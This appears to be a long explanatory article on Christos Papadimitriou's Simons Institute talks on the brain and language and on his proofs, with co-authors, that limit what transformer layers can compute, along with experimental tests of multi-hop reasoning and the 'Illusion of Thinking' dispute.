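# Christos Papadimitriou's Simons Institute talks on large language models and the brain

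## What Papadimitriou said at the Simons Institute, and what is on record

Christos Papadimitriou is a Greek-American computer scientist at Columbia University. He became known for his work in complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or communication a computing task requires. Since 2013 he has also worked on how the brain produces language, and he has spoken about this at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley, California. Over the same period he has written about what large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can and cannot compute. Both lines of work concern how networks of simple units come to handle language and where they fail.

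Papadimitriou was born in Athens in 1949 and earned his doctorate at Princeton with a thesis on the complexity of optimization problems. He taught at Harvard, MIT, Stanford and elsewhere, then for 22 years at the University of California, Berkeley, according to the Simons Foundation's *Christos Papadimitriou, Ph.D*. His prizes include the Knuth Prize, the Gödel Prize and the IEEE John von Neumann Medal, and he has written three novels. When he moved to Columbia, its Computer Science Department wrote in *Christos Papadimitriou* that he had spent four decades studying how quickly computers can solve problems and what obstacles prevent fast solutions. Columbia Engineering's *Christos Papadimitriou* lists evolution, economics and the brain among the fields he studies through what he calls the "algorithmic lens". It also credits him with helping to found algorithmic game theory, which studies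 computation when the participants are people or firms pursuing their own interests.

While at Berkeley, Papadimitriou was the Simons Institute's Senior Scientist, a post listed in his speaker biography for a Microsoft lecture, *Computational Ideas and the Theory of Evolution*. The Institute opened on 1 July 2012 with a $60 million grant from the Simons Foundation and has its own building on the Berkeley campus, according to Channel Galaxy's *About Simons Institute*. It brings together established researchers and younger scholars in theoretical computer science and related fields, and posts recordings of many of its talks on YouTube.

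The Simons Foundation describes two strands in his present work. In the first, he builds simplified models of neural circuits that are consistent with the basic findings of neuroscience and tries to make them perform cognitive tasks, most recently learning language. These models do not use backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks, which sends error signals backwards through the network to adjust every connection. In the second, he studies the power and limits of "the current decade's learning machines". AI Institutes' *People Directory Grid* lists him as a co-principal investigator of ARNI, an institute for the joint study of artificial and natural intelligence, and as co-lead of its work on language and vision.

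### Three appearances on the brain and language

Two of Papadimitriou's appearances at the Institute dealt directly with brains, prediction and language. An earlier talk introduced the audience there to the theory behind his later work.

| Date | Event | Format | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April 2018 | Workshop "Computational Theories of the Brain" | Talk, "Computation with Assemblies" | Title, schedule and video |
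| Online by 13 March 2019 | "The Predictive Brain", with Michael Pollan, Celeste Kidd and Bruno Olshausen | Public panel | Title, speakers and a video of about 85 minutes |
| 2024 | Workshop "Understanding Higher-Level Intelligence from AI, Psychology, and Neuroscience Perspectives" | Virtual talk, "What neural machinery is needed for language acquisition" | Title, video and a catalogue description |

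No transcript of any of the three has come to light.

The 2018 workshop ran for four days, and the blog Nuit Blanche (2018) reproduced its schedule when the videos went online. Papadimitriou was scheduled to speak from 9:45 to 10:30 on the last morning. The "assemblies" of his title are sets of neurons that fire together and stand for a word, an object or an idea. The schedule includes no abstract, so the title is the only written evidence of what he covered. Several other speakers, among them Timothy Lillicrap of DeepMind, discussed how deep learning relates to the brain. Leslie Valiant of Harvard and Nancy Lynch of MIT came, like Papadimitriou, from theoretical computer science. Two plenary discussions covered what current theories of brain computation were missing and how anyone could test or falsify them.

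The panel is harder to document, and its exact date is uncertain. On 13 March 2019, a user of the HTM Forum, a discussion site for brain-inspired computing, posted a link to it and called it "recent" (momiji, 2019, *Predictive Brain*). The four names come from *The Predictive Brain*, an entry in Class Central's catalogue of online courses and lectures. Pollan is a journalist who had recently written about psychedelic drugs and the mind, Kidd a psychologist who studies how people learn and form beliefs, and Olshausen a Berkeley neuroscientist who works on vision. A video aggregator's copy of the recording, *the predictive brain*, runs for 1 hour, 25 minutes and 40 seconds and has no summary of the discussion.

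In neuroscience, "predictive brain" usually refers to the theory that the brain constantly predicts incoming sensory signals and uses the errors to correct its predictions. LLMs also learn by predicting and being corrected, but the evidence does not support reading the panel as an early commentary on them. The recording was online more than three years before ChatGPT existed, nothing in the title or the choice of speakers points to language models, and there is no written record of what Papadimitriou said. He may have endorsed the predictive theory, attacked it or talked about something else.

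Slightly more is on record about the 2024 talk. Class Central's entry, *What Neural Machinery is Needed for Language Acquisition*, describes it as a virtual talk by Papadimitriou on the neural mechanisms by which the brain acquires language, with implications for human cognition and advanced AI systems. The wording is the catalogue's own and reads like promotional copy, so the remark about AI systems should not be attributed to him. The entry is undated, but its description echoes the 2024 workshop's long title, as given in the catalogue's entry for another session, *Understanding Higher-Level Intelligence from AI, Psychology, and Neuroscience Perspectives*, closely enough that attributing the talk to that workshop is fairly safe.

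When he asked "what neural machinery is needed" in the title, he probably meant how few known brain mechanisms are enough for a network to learn language. His other work from the period suggests this. In June 2023 he gave a plenary lecture at ICASSP, a large conference on signal processing, and his slides (Papadimitriou, 2023) include an experiment in which a simulated learner hears two-word sentences such as "doggie runs" while the matching scene is present. Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Simulated Language Acquisition in a Biologically Realistic Model of the Brain*, later built a learner of this kind from six widely accepted principles of neuroscience. This reading fits the title and the dates, but without a transcript it remains an inference.

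The 2023 slides also list ways in which AI lagged behind brains. Papadimitriou credited the list to ChatGPT, so presenting it does not mean he agreed with every item.

Class Central lists a similarly titled talk by Papadimitriou, *How Does the Brain Create Language?*, from the YouTube channel of Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences. The recording sometimes turns up beside the Simons talks, but it does not count as an appearance at the Institute. No written account of the three Simons appearances contains a remark by him on AI risk, safety or regulation.

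### The Institute's programme on language models

The Simons Institute began to focus seriously on language models in August 2023, about nine months after ChatGPT's release, with a workshop on LLMs and the transformer, the network design behind most of them. *Large Language Models* (Douglas, 2023), a set of lectures for readers trained in mathematics or physics, had already asked how a system that learns only to predict the next word can perform other tasks that seem to require intelligence. That question drew many theorists to the subject that summer.

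A special year on the same subject followed in 2024–2025, opening in September 2024 with a "boot camp" of introductory talks. The Stanford researcher Surya Ganguli, who had also been on the 2018 brain workshop's schedule, lectured there on LLMs from the viewpoints of physics, neuroscience and theory, under the title *On large language models and transformers*. By spring 2025 attention had moved to what might come after existing methods. IVADO, the Montreal AI consortium that collaborated with the Institute, noted in its announcement *The Future of Language Models and Transformers* that researchers had scaled transformers up on vast amounts of static data. It asked what should come next, with data efficiency, training methods and new architectures as possible answers. In April 2025 the Institute also held a public panel on why LLMs had surprised almost everyone, including specialists.

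Papadimitriou's participation in these events is unconfirmed. His name is not on the published schedule for August 2023 or the agenda for February 2025, though the August schedule leaves some panellists and short talks unnamed, so he could have spoken there. The four listed speakers on the April panel were Anil Ananthaswamy, Dileep George, Azalia Mirhoseini and Luke Zettlemoyer, according to Let's Play Index's *The Move Toward AGI*. The most important gap is that it is unknown whether he spoke at the autumn 2024 workshop "Transformers as a Computational Model". That workshop is the most likely place for him to have spoken about LLMs at the Institute, because it covered the same subject as the limits he and his colleagues had proved for transformers.

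The 2024 virtual talk is therefore his only confirmed Simons appearance from the years of the programme, and its announced subject was the brain. His papers are much better evidence of what he thinks about LLMs than anything now available from the Institute, though readers need some familiarity with how these models work to follow them.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary; GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has a vocabulary of about 50,000. The text a user supplies is the prompt. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 runs.

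In mathematical terms, the model assigns a probability to a whole text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ by multiplying its predictions together:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Training adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the model assigns real text a higher probability. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

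Most LLMs use a design called the transformer. It first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. In each layer, every position gathers information from other positions, and then a small neural network processes each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token.

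Attention heads gather information from different positions in the text. For each position, a head computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update a position, the head multiplies that position's query with the key of every position up to and including its own, which gives one score per position. It then takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the value vectors. If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output consists mostly of the first position's value. In the sentence "The dog that chased the cats was tired", a head working at "was" might put most of its weight on "dog", which would help the model keep track of who was tired.

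A layer contains many heads working in parallel, and each layer of GPT-3 has 96. The theory relies on how little a single head can pass on. In GPT-3, a head's output is a list of 128 numbers, whether the prompt contains ten tokens or a thousand, and computers store each number with limited precision. The number of layers is also fixed, so a longer prompt does not give the model more successive steps of computation before it produces the next token.

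A hallucination is an answer that conflicts with the facts, the training data or the prompt. People tend to think of the first case, such as an invented court ruling or a wrong date, where the model may never have had the right information. A conflict with the prompt is stranger because the model was given the information it needed. For example, a prompt might state that Mary is John's mother and that Mary is a surgeon, and the model might answer that John's mother is a lawyer. The error lies in combining two facts, which is why a complexity theorist might be able to help explain it.

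The usual remedy is chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering: John's mother is Mary; Mary is a surgeon; so John's mother is a surgeon. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so once it has written "Mary", the second step is a simple lookup. Writing out the steps also lets the model do more sequential computation than its fixed stack of layers allows, though each token requires another run through the whole network.

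## Proofs about what transformers cannot compute

In February 2024, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou published *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, which examined whether hallucinations have root causes in the transformer's architecture. Their proofs tie errors like the one about John's mother to that architecture. Papadimitriou was then a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind in Zurich, Binghui Peng was at Columbia, and Srini Narayanan was at Google.

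Earlier proofs of this kind concerned tasks that few people would give a chatbot. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that transformers cannot recognise certain simple patterns, such as whether a sentence contains an even number of negations, but the limit seems to apply only to unrealistically long inputs. In 2023 Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky proved that a single layer cannot find three numbers in a list that add up to zero modulo some large number. Peng and colleagues wanted to prove that transformers cannot do a task closer to what people use language models for.

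They settled on function composition. A function in this sense is a table with one answer for each entry, such as father-of or birthday-of, and composing two functions means looking up the answer from one table in the other. Their opening example, from another paper on hallucinations, is a model's wrong answer when asked when Frédéric Chopin's father was born. The prompt said that his father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas was born on 15 April 1771, so the model only had to apply father-of to Frédéric and then birthday-of to Nicolas. Reading requires composition too. If "it" refers to "this deficiency", and "this deficiency" refers to something in the previous sentence, a reader has to follow both references to understand "it".

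### Two lookups in one layer

In the formal version of the task, n sentences describe a function g ("the mother of John is Helen"), another n sentences describe a function f ("Helen is a doctor"), and a question asks for f(g(x)), here the profession of John's mother. One transformer layer must produce the answer at the position of the word "John". By Theorem 1 of the paper, no layer can do this reliably when

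H(d + 1)p < n log n

Here H is the number of attention heads in the layer, d is the length of the list of numbers each head outputs, p is the number of bits that store each number, and the logarithm is base 2. The limit holds for every setting of the layer's weights, so training cannot remove it.

The proof uses communication complexity, the study of how many bits separate parties must exchange to compute something together. The parties are assumed to have unlimited computing power. In this proof, Faye knows the table f, Grace knows the table g, and Xavier must find f(g(x)). All three know x. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other.

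Grace's messages are not counted, so she may as well send Xavier the value g(x). Xavier then needs one entry from Faye's table, but Faye does not know which one, because she has heard nothing from Grace. There are nⁿ possible tables, and a message that identifies the right one needs n log n bits. If Faye sends fewer, she must send the same message for at least two tables. Those tables differ at some entry, and when g(x) points to that entry, Xavier cannot tell which answer is correct.

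A transformer layer puts Faye in this position. At "John", each head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors divided by the sum of the weights. Both sums split into the parts that come from Faye's, Grace's and Xavier's sentences:

output = (F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′)

F is a list of d numbers and F′ is a single number, however many sentences Faye has. She can compute both from her own tokens and the token "John". To reproduce the whole layer, she needs to send Xavier only d + 1 numbers of p bits for each of H heads. If the layer always answered correctly, H(d + 1)p bits would be enough for a task that requires n log n bits, which is impossible when H(d + 1)p is smaller than n log n.

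Informally, the head at "John" has to assign weights to all the professions before the name "Helen" has reached its position. It cannot pick out Helen's entry, so it would have to fit the whole table into a few averages.

The theorem also gives a minimum error rate. If Faye's message falls R bits short of n log n, the answer is wrong with probability at least R/(3n log n), averaged over random functions and queries. A layer with 12 heads, a head dimension of 64 and 16-bit precision passes on 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits. Tables with 2,048 entries need 2,048 × 11 = 22,528 bits, so R is 10,048 and the layer must be wrong at least about 15% of the time. This formula is loose, and applying the inequality behind it directly to these numbers gives about 36%. If Faye sent as many complete entries as would fit, Xavier would be wrong at most 45% of the time, so the lowest possible error rate for the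 three players is between 36% and 45%. A real layer may do worse, since Faye could choose a clever code and an attention head only adds things up.

The condition is harder to meet for larger models. Peng and colleagues wrote that the dimension parameters are typically in the hundreds, but the condition depends on the number of heads multiplied by the dimension. A layer of GPT-3 passes on 198,144 bits at 16-bit precision, so the theorem applies to it only when each table has more than about 14,000 entries. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at once, so no prompt that fit could meet the condition for even one of its 96 layers.

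### Looking up a single fact

Grace's table plays almost no part in the proof, because Xavier is simply given g(x). Peng and colleagues therefore remarked that they had really proved it impossible to evaluate the single function f. Their example is a prompt that lists the birthplaces of many famous people and ends "where was Einstein born?" One small layer also fails on this prompt if the answer must appear at the last token. That token is not "Einstein", so a head at that position has no way to favour Einstein's entry.

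When the name itself is in the last position, how large a single layer must be depends on how the input is laid out. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (Hampe, Strobl and colleagues, 2025) extends earlier work by Lena Strobl and others on this task. The prompt is a list of key–value pairs, such as names and birthplaces, followed by one key. If each key shares a position with its value, one layer with a single head and vectors of just four numbers can find the right value, with a precision that grows only as log N for a vocabulary of N tokens. If the value sits in the position after the key, as it would in ordinary text, a single layer needs Hdp to be at least (N log N)/3. The head can find the matching key, but the value is in the next position, which does not yet contain any information about the key. With two layers, the first can copy each key into its value's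 position, and the second can then find the value.

Hampe and colleagues also trained small one-layer models on both layouts, with 100 pairs and a vocabulary of 1,000. Models with 16 or more dimensions passed 99% accuracy when each key and its value were in the same position, but accuracy stayed below 1% when they were in neighbouring positions.

A small single layer still cannot compose functions when keys and values are put together, because the head at "John" would need Helen's entry before the layer has looked up "Helen". The result also does not depend on limited precision. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) treats composition with exact real numbers. According to Hampe and colleagues' summary, *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) shows that a single layer can compose functions only if its number of heads, its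 embedding dimension or the size of the small network after attention grows as a power of n.

Peng and colleagues ended their paper by challenging others to design an attention layer that their arguments don't apply to and that still works well in practice. They warned that avoiding a proof technique does not guarantee better performance. *Poly-attention* (2026) describes a higher-order form of attention in which one head can compose any fixed number of functions. It also proves that Strassen attention, a competing design, needs nearly n heads to compose three functions.

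### Chain of thought

Chain of thought avoids the limit in Theorem 1 because it splits a composition into separate lookups. Peng and colleagues acknowledged this and then considered long chains such as f(f(f(…f(x)…))), where each answer is the next entry to look up. They proved in Theorem 2 that, to solve such a chain, a single layer must write a number of steps that grows at least as fast as √(n/(Hdp)).

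They derived it from pointer chasing, a problem that Papadimitriou and Michael Sipser posed in 1982. Alice holds one half of a table and Bob the other. Every entry in Alice's half points into Bob's, and every entry in Bob's points into Alice's, so following the chain means alternating between them. They can do this with few bits by sending one short message per link. If they are allowed too few rounds of messages, they have to send a very large number of bits.

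Alice and Bob can simulate a transformer layer writing one token by sending each other the sums from their halves of the table, which takes H(d + 1)p bits each way. If a model could finish the chain in R written steps, they could do so in 2R rounds of communication. If R were much smaller than the number of links, this would contradict the known limits on pointer chasing.

Theorem 2 is much less severe than it sounds, because in effect it requires the model to write about one step per function in the chain, as a person with pencil and paper would. The proof's hard cases compose about √(n/(Hdp))/100 functions, and the bound on written steps grows at the same rate. The "far more tokens" in the paper's introduction is relative to the short note that settles a single composition. For the 12-head layer above, the proof's hard case reaches one function only when the table has about 120 million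 entries, and ten functions when it has 12 billion. Models that write thousands of tokens before answering have room for a step per function in any chain likely to come up in practice.

At the end of 2024, Chen, Peng and Wu noted in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* that a one-layer transformer can compute a similar chain of L functions by writing out L steps, and that its size then needs to grow only as a power of log n. Writing the steps is therefore sufficient as well as necessary. However, the result guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

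### Limits from memory

Real language models have dozens of layers, and for these Peng and colleagues used a different argument, based on memory. The class L contains the problems a program can solve using working memory that grows only logarithmically with the input length. Such a program can read the input any number of times but can store little more than a few counters and positions.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers fits within these limits if the precision of its numbers also grows only logarithmically. To compute one attention output, a program loops over the tokens and keeps running totals. The next layer needs the outputs of the first, which would take too much memory to store, so the program recomputes each one whenever it needs it. This is slow, but it saves enough memory to work for any fixed number of layers. Peng and colleagues credited William Merrill and Ashish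 Sabharwal with a tighter result from 2023, which places transformers in TC⁰. This class lies inside L and consists of the problems that fixed-depth circuits with threshold gates can solve.

Some simple-looking problems probably lie outside L. One is reachability, which asks whether a traveller can get from place A to place B along a given set of one-way roads. A program that could always guess the right road would need to remember only its current place. Without guessing, the obvious methods keep a record of where they have been. NL is the class of problems that a program can solve in logarithmic memory if it may guess in this way. Reachability is one of the hardest problems in NL, so solving it in logarithmic memory without guessing would prove that L = NL. The same is true of 2-SAT, which asks whether a list of conditions of the form "X or Y" can all hold at once, where X and Y can each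 be a statement or its negation.

By Theorem 3, transformers of fixed depth cannot solve reachability or 2-SAT on inputs of every length unless L = NL. They also cannot evaluate arbitrary circuits of logical or arithmetic operations, or solve Horn-SAT, which covers chains of rules such as "if A and B, then C", unless L = P. P contains the problems solvable in polynomial time. L = P would be an even greater surprise than L = NL, because NL lies inside P.

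Neither question appears to have been settled by December 2026, although AI systems resolved many old problems in complexity theory that year. The nearest result is a proof that L = RL = BPL, which OpenAI released in October, as Lance Fortnow reported in *Open No More* (2026). OpenAI later released a version for the proof checker Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). The proof means that random coin flips do not let algorithms with logarithmic memory solve any more problems, but it does not cover guessing. In November William Hoza's *NL = UL* (2026) equated NL with UL, the version in which at most one series of guesses may succeed. That result would have followed immediately if anyone had already proved L = NL. The better-known P versus NP question was also open on 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the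 Crown* (2026).

Even if both conjectures are true, Theorem 3 leaves much unresolved. Peng and colleagues pointed out that it is asymptotic, meaning that it applies only beyond some unknown input length, and that logarithmic memory is enough for tasks whose depth is below about log N, where N is the prompt length. For a million tokens, log N is about 20, and GPT-3 has 96 layers. A transformer whose depth grows with log N can also solve reachability, as Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025. Lijie Chen's lecture slides, *Theoretical Aspects of Transformers*, explain the method, in which each stage doubles the length of the routes the model has checked. Twenty doublings therefore cover routes of a million steps.

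Peng and colleagues offered Theorem 3 as a large part of the explanation for the errors that Nouha Dziri and colleagues had measured on multiplication and logic puzzles. But the theorem doesn't explain why a transformer would fail at multiplication. Evaluating arbitrary circuits of small operations is hard for P, but multiplying two numbers is a special case that TC⁰ circuits can handle. If models do fail at it, the cause is probably their training or the number of steps they take.

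Chain of thought narrows the scope of Theorem 3 more than any of these caveats. Chen and colleagues report that Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer that writes intermediate steps can simulate any polynomial-time algorithm. That includes algorithms for reachability, 2-SAT and circuit evaluation, so the theorem limits only models that answer at once or after few steps. According to *Theoretical Aspects of Transformers*, the transformer in the known constructions writes a number of tokens proportional to the size of the circuit it simulates, which can be far more than the prompt contains.

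### Several layers without conjectures

Theorem 3 covers many layers, but unlike Theorem 1, which covers only one, it depends on unproved conjectures. In December 2024 Chen, Peng and Wu proved a limit for several layers without relying on any conjecture. Peng was by then at the Simons Institute, during its special year on language models, and his co-authors were at Berkeley.

Their task is a chain of L functions in which each stage takes the previous result and a new piece of the query:

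i₁ = f₁(w₁), i₂ = f₂(w₂, i₁), …, i_L = f_L(w_L, i_{L−1})

They proved that a transformer with L layers cannot solve it when

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt. With one more layer, a transformer whose size grows only as a power of log n can solve it. One extra layer can therefore replace an enormous increase in width.

The proof depends on the order of the prompt, which lists the functions backwards and puts the query last. The text describing the last function comes first. Because tokens receive no information from later positions, that text never receives the intermediate results. Chen and colleagues treated the parts of the prompt as players in a line who exchange messages once per layer. After each round, they found a large set of possible functions that would have produced the same messages. Enough of these remain after L rounds that the last player cannot determine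 the answer.

This one-way flow also let them prove their result without a breakthrough in circuit complexity that theorists have sought for decades. Hahn had suggested that a similar proof for encoders, transformers in which every token can see every other, would require that breakthrough. Encoders are much better at this task, and the number of layers they need grows only with log L. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) gives a construction in which each layer doubles the number of functions composed, for a related task where some of the functions are stored in the model's weights.

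The formula sets an extremely weak limit on real models. For two layers, the exponent is 1/256. The 12-head layer above has Hdp = 12,288, and the theorem would apply to a two-layer model of that width only with a prompt of about 10¹⁰⁴⁷ tokens. For one layer, the formula requires about 10⁶⁵ tokens, whereas Theorem 1 applies to tables of 2,048 entries. The multi-layer proof is valuable because it shows what kind of limit exists, and that depth and written steps can overcome it but width cannot.

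Others have since built on the method. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) adapts it to models that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, a variant that needs less computation and that many developers use for long texts. On the same kind of chain, even a very large number of linear layers cannot make up for one missing layer of ordinary attention. In *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026), Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues modified the task so that a very shallow quantum circuit can solve it, while a transformer of fixed depth still needs a width that grows as a power of n.

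## Tests of these limits in working language models

Peng and Papadimitriou's proofs set only weak limits on models of realistic size, so they don't settle whether real chatbots fail at composition. In a small trial described in Appendix A of the 2024 paper, Peng and colleagues gave six short prompts to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and to Google's Bard before 21 January 2024. The models could reason step by step, and the appendix shows only their final answers.

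| Prompt, in brief | Correct answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fayes is west of Xaive and south of Ken. Where is Ken, seen from Xaive? | Northwest | East | Northeast | Not enough information |
| Amy is southwest of Ben. Cindy is due north of Ben and northeast of Amy. Who is further from Amy? | Cindy | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| Jan was born a year after Nancy, who is seven years older than John. What is the age gap between Jan and John? | 6 years | 8 days | 8 years | 8 years |
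| Alice is Bob's younger sister, and Bob is Tim's elder brother. Is Alice younger than Tim? | Not enough information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aig is Bef's son, and Caf is Aig's son. Does Aig have grandchildren? | Not enough information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aya is Bob's father. Bob is Cindy's mother, and Charlie is her father. Does Aya have a grandchild? | Yes | Not enough information | Yes | No |

Seventeen of the 18 answers are wrong. Peng and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. They described the answers as typical but did not report how many prompts they tried or how often they repeated each one, so the trial gives no error rate. The trial also does not test Theorem 1, because each prompt contains two to four facts, whereas the theorem needs tables with thousands of entries, and the models could write out the intermediate steps that avoid the limit.

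### "Faith and Fate"

For a full experiment, Peng and colleagues referred readers to *Faith and Fate* (2023), in which Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two other models between January and May 2023. The three tasks were multiplying numbers of up to five digits, solving logic puzzles about the residents of a row of houses, and choosing numbers from a list to get the highest sum without taking two adjacent numbers. The researchers broke each task down into a graph of elementary steps so they could measure its depth and check a model's working as well as its answer. Each model answered 500 test questions per task.

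GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. According to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*, it solved all puzzles with two houses and two attributes per house, but only 10% of those with four of each and none with five. Dziri's blog summary *Faith and fate* (2023) reports that worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy on three-digit multiplication to 92% but left it near zero on the hardest problems.

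To test whether the models had lacked practice, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, including three-digit by three-digit and four-digit by two-digit ones. GPT-3 then did almost perfectly on new problems of those sizes, but got only 2% of four-digit by three-digit problems right. Training on written-out working produced the same pattern, and so did a much longer training run that cost $50,000.

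On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size missing from the training with written working, 82.3% of the correct answers followed at least one wrong step in the working. Dziri and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 had memorised many products from its original training data. The models had also learned regularities that give part of an answer with little computation. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers.

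Peng and colleagues thought these results agreed well with Theorem 3, because accuracy fell quickly as the tasks got deeper. But accumulating errors would cause the same decline even in a system with unlimited memory. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 100-step calculation is right only 37% of the time. Dziri and colleagues made a similar mathematical argument themselves, and noted that transformers can in principle express all of their tasks.

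Training and the format of the input can also greatly affect performance. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained transformers to add numbers of up to 20 digits. When they included extra information about each digit's position, the model added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% without it. Addition is easier than multiplication, but the experiment shows that a transformer can fail badly at a task that its architecture allows.

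### Combining facts without writing anything down

A closer test of Theorem 1 is a two-hop question, in which the answer to one lookup determines the next, asked without letting the model write out its steps. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, put the facts in the prompt and found that LLMs tended to guess at random when the prompt also contained distracting facts. They then trained a three-layer transformer on an artificial version of the task. It guessed at random for a long time, then suddenly reached 100% accuracy. Three layers are therefore enough for problems of that size, and the much deeper LLMs probably failed because of how they were trained.

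Most other studies use facts that the model learned in training, which Theorem 1 does not cover because it concerns tables in the prompt. Fair tests with such facts are also hard to design, since a model may have seen the first and last items together in training and not need the middle one. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. They excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in the training data.

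Invented facts avoid this problem. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments in which GPT-4o and the smaller Llama 3 8B learned fictional facts through extra training. Without written steps, the models could not combine two fictional facts, though they could sometimes combine a fictional fact with a real one. They answered with high accuracy when they could write out the middle step, so they had learned the facts but could not chain them in a single pass.

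Newer models do better with real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning first.

| Model | Two lookups | Three lookups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
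| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four lookups, every model performed at or near chance. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning directly, so he rejected any response that came back with reasoning and counted it as wrong. Some hidden reasoning may have got through, though this is unlikely.

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with a count from 1 to 300. The numbers carry no information about the answer, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. Adding the count raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two lookups and from 18% to 34% on three.

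Greenblatt also ran a version much like the task in Theorem 1, in which the prompt included a table for each lookup. When he repeated the question and the tables, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered every question that needed two or three lookups and more than 75% of those that needed four. Repetition probably helps because information in these models flows only forwards, so when the model processes the second copy of a table, it can use results from the first. The tables, such as prizewinners by year, were far too short for the theorem to apply, so the test doesn't contradict the proof. It shows that current models can compose functions of the size found in ordinary prompts.

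Models have improved unevenly at combining facts without written steps. In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that they would still struggle with this, and posed two test questions for 2026. The first asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered correctly in all 128 attempts. The second asked which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, so lead). Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% of the time with the added counting, and Opus 4.5 was wrong in all 128 attempts.

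### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, a team at Apple reported that reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, also broke down on long problems, even though these chains should let them escape the limits on a single pass. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested the models on four puzzles whose size the team could increase gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks need at least 255.

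Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a pair of DeepSeek models on puzzles of different sizes, comparing performance with and without written reasoning. They took 25 samples at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. The models without written reasoning did as well or better on the easiest puzzles. Written reasoning helped on medium-sized ones, as the theory would suggest. On the largest, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. The reasoning models wrote less as the puzzles approached that size, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help.

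Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. Its strongest point concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which actors and their agents share a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, yet Shojaee and colleagues marked models wrong for failing to solve it. Lawsen also argued that models cut long lists of moves short. When asked for a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, several models succeeded with very high accuracy, though Lawsen acknowledged running too few trials for firm statistics. Writing a program is a different test, since the standard solution is a few lines long and appears in many textbooks, while listing the moves means carrying out that solution without error.

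The output limit alone cannot explain the Hanoi results. A solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with ten trials per setting. It still had trouble at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports that token limits were not the main cause of failure.

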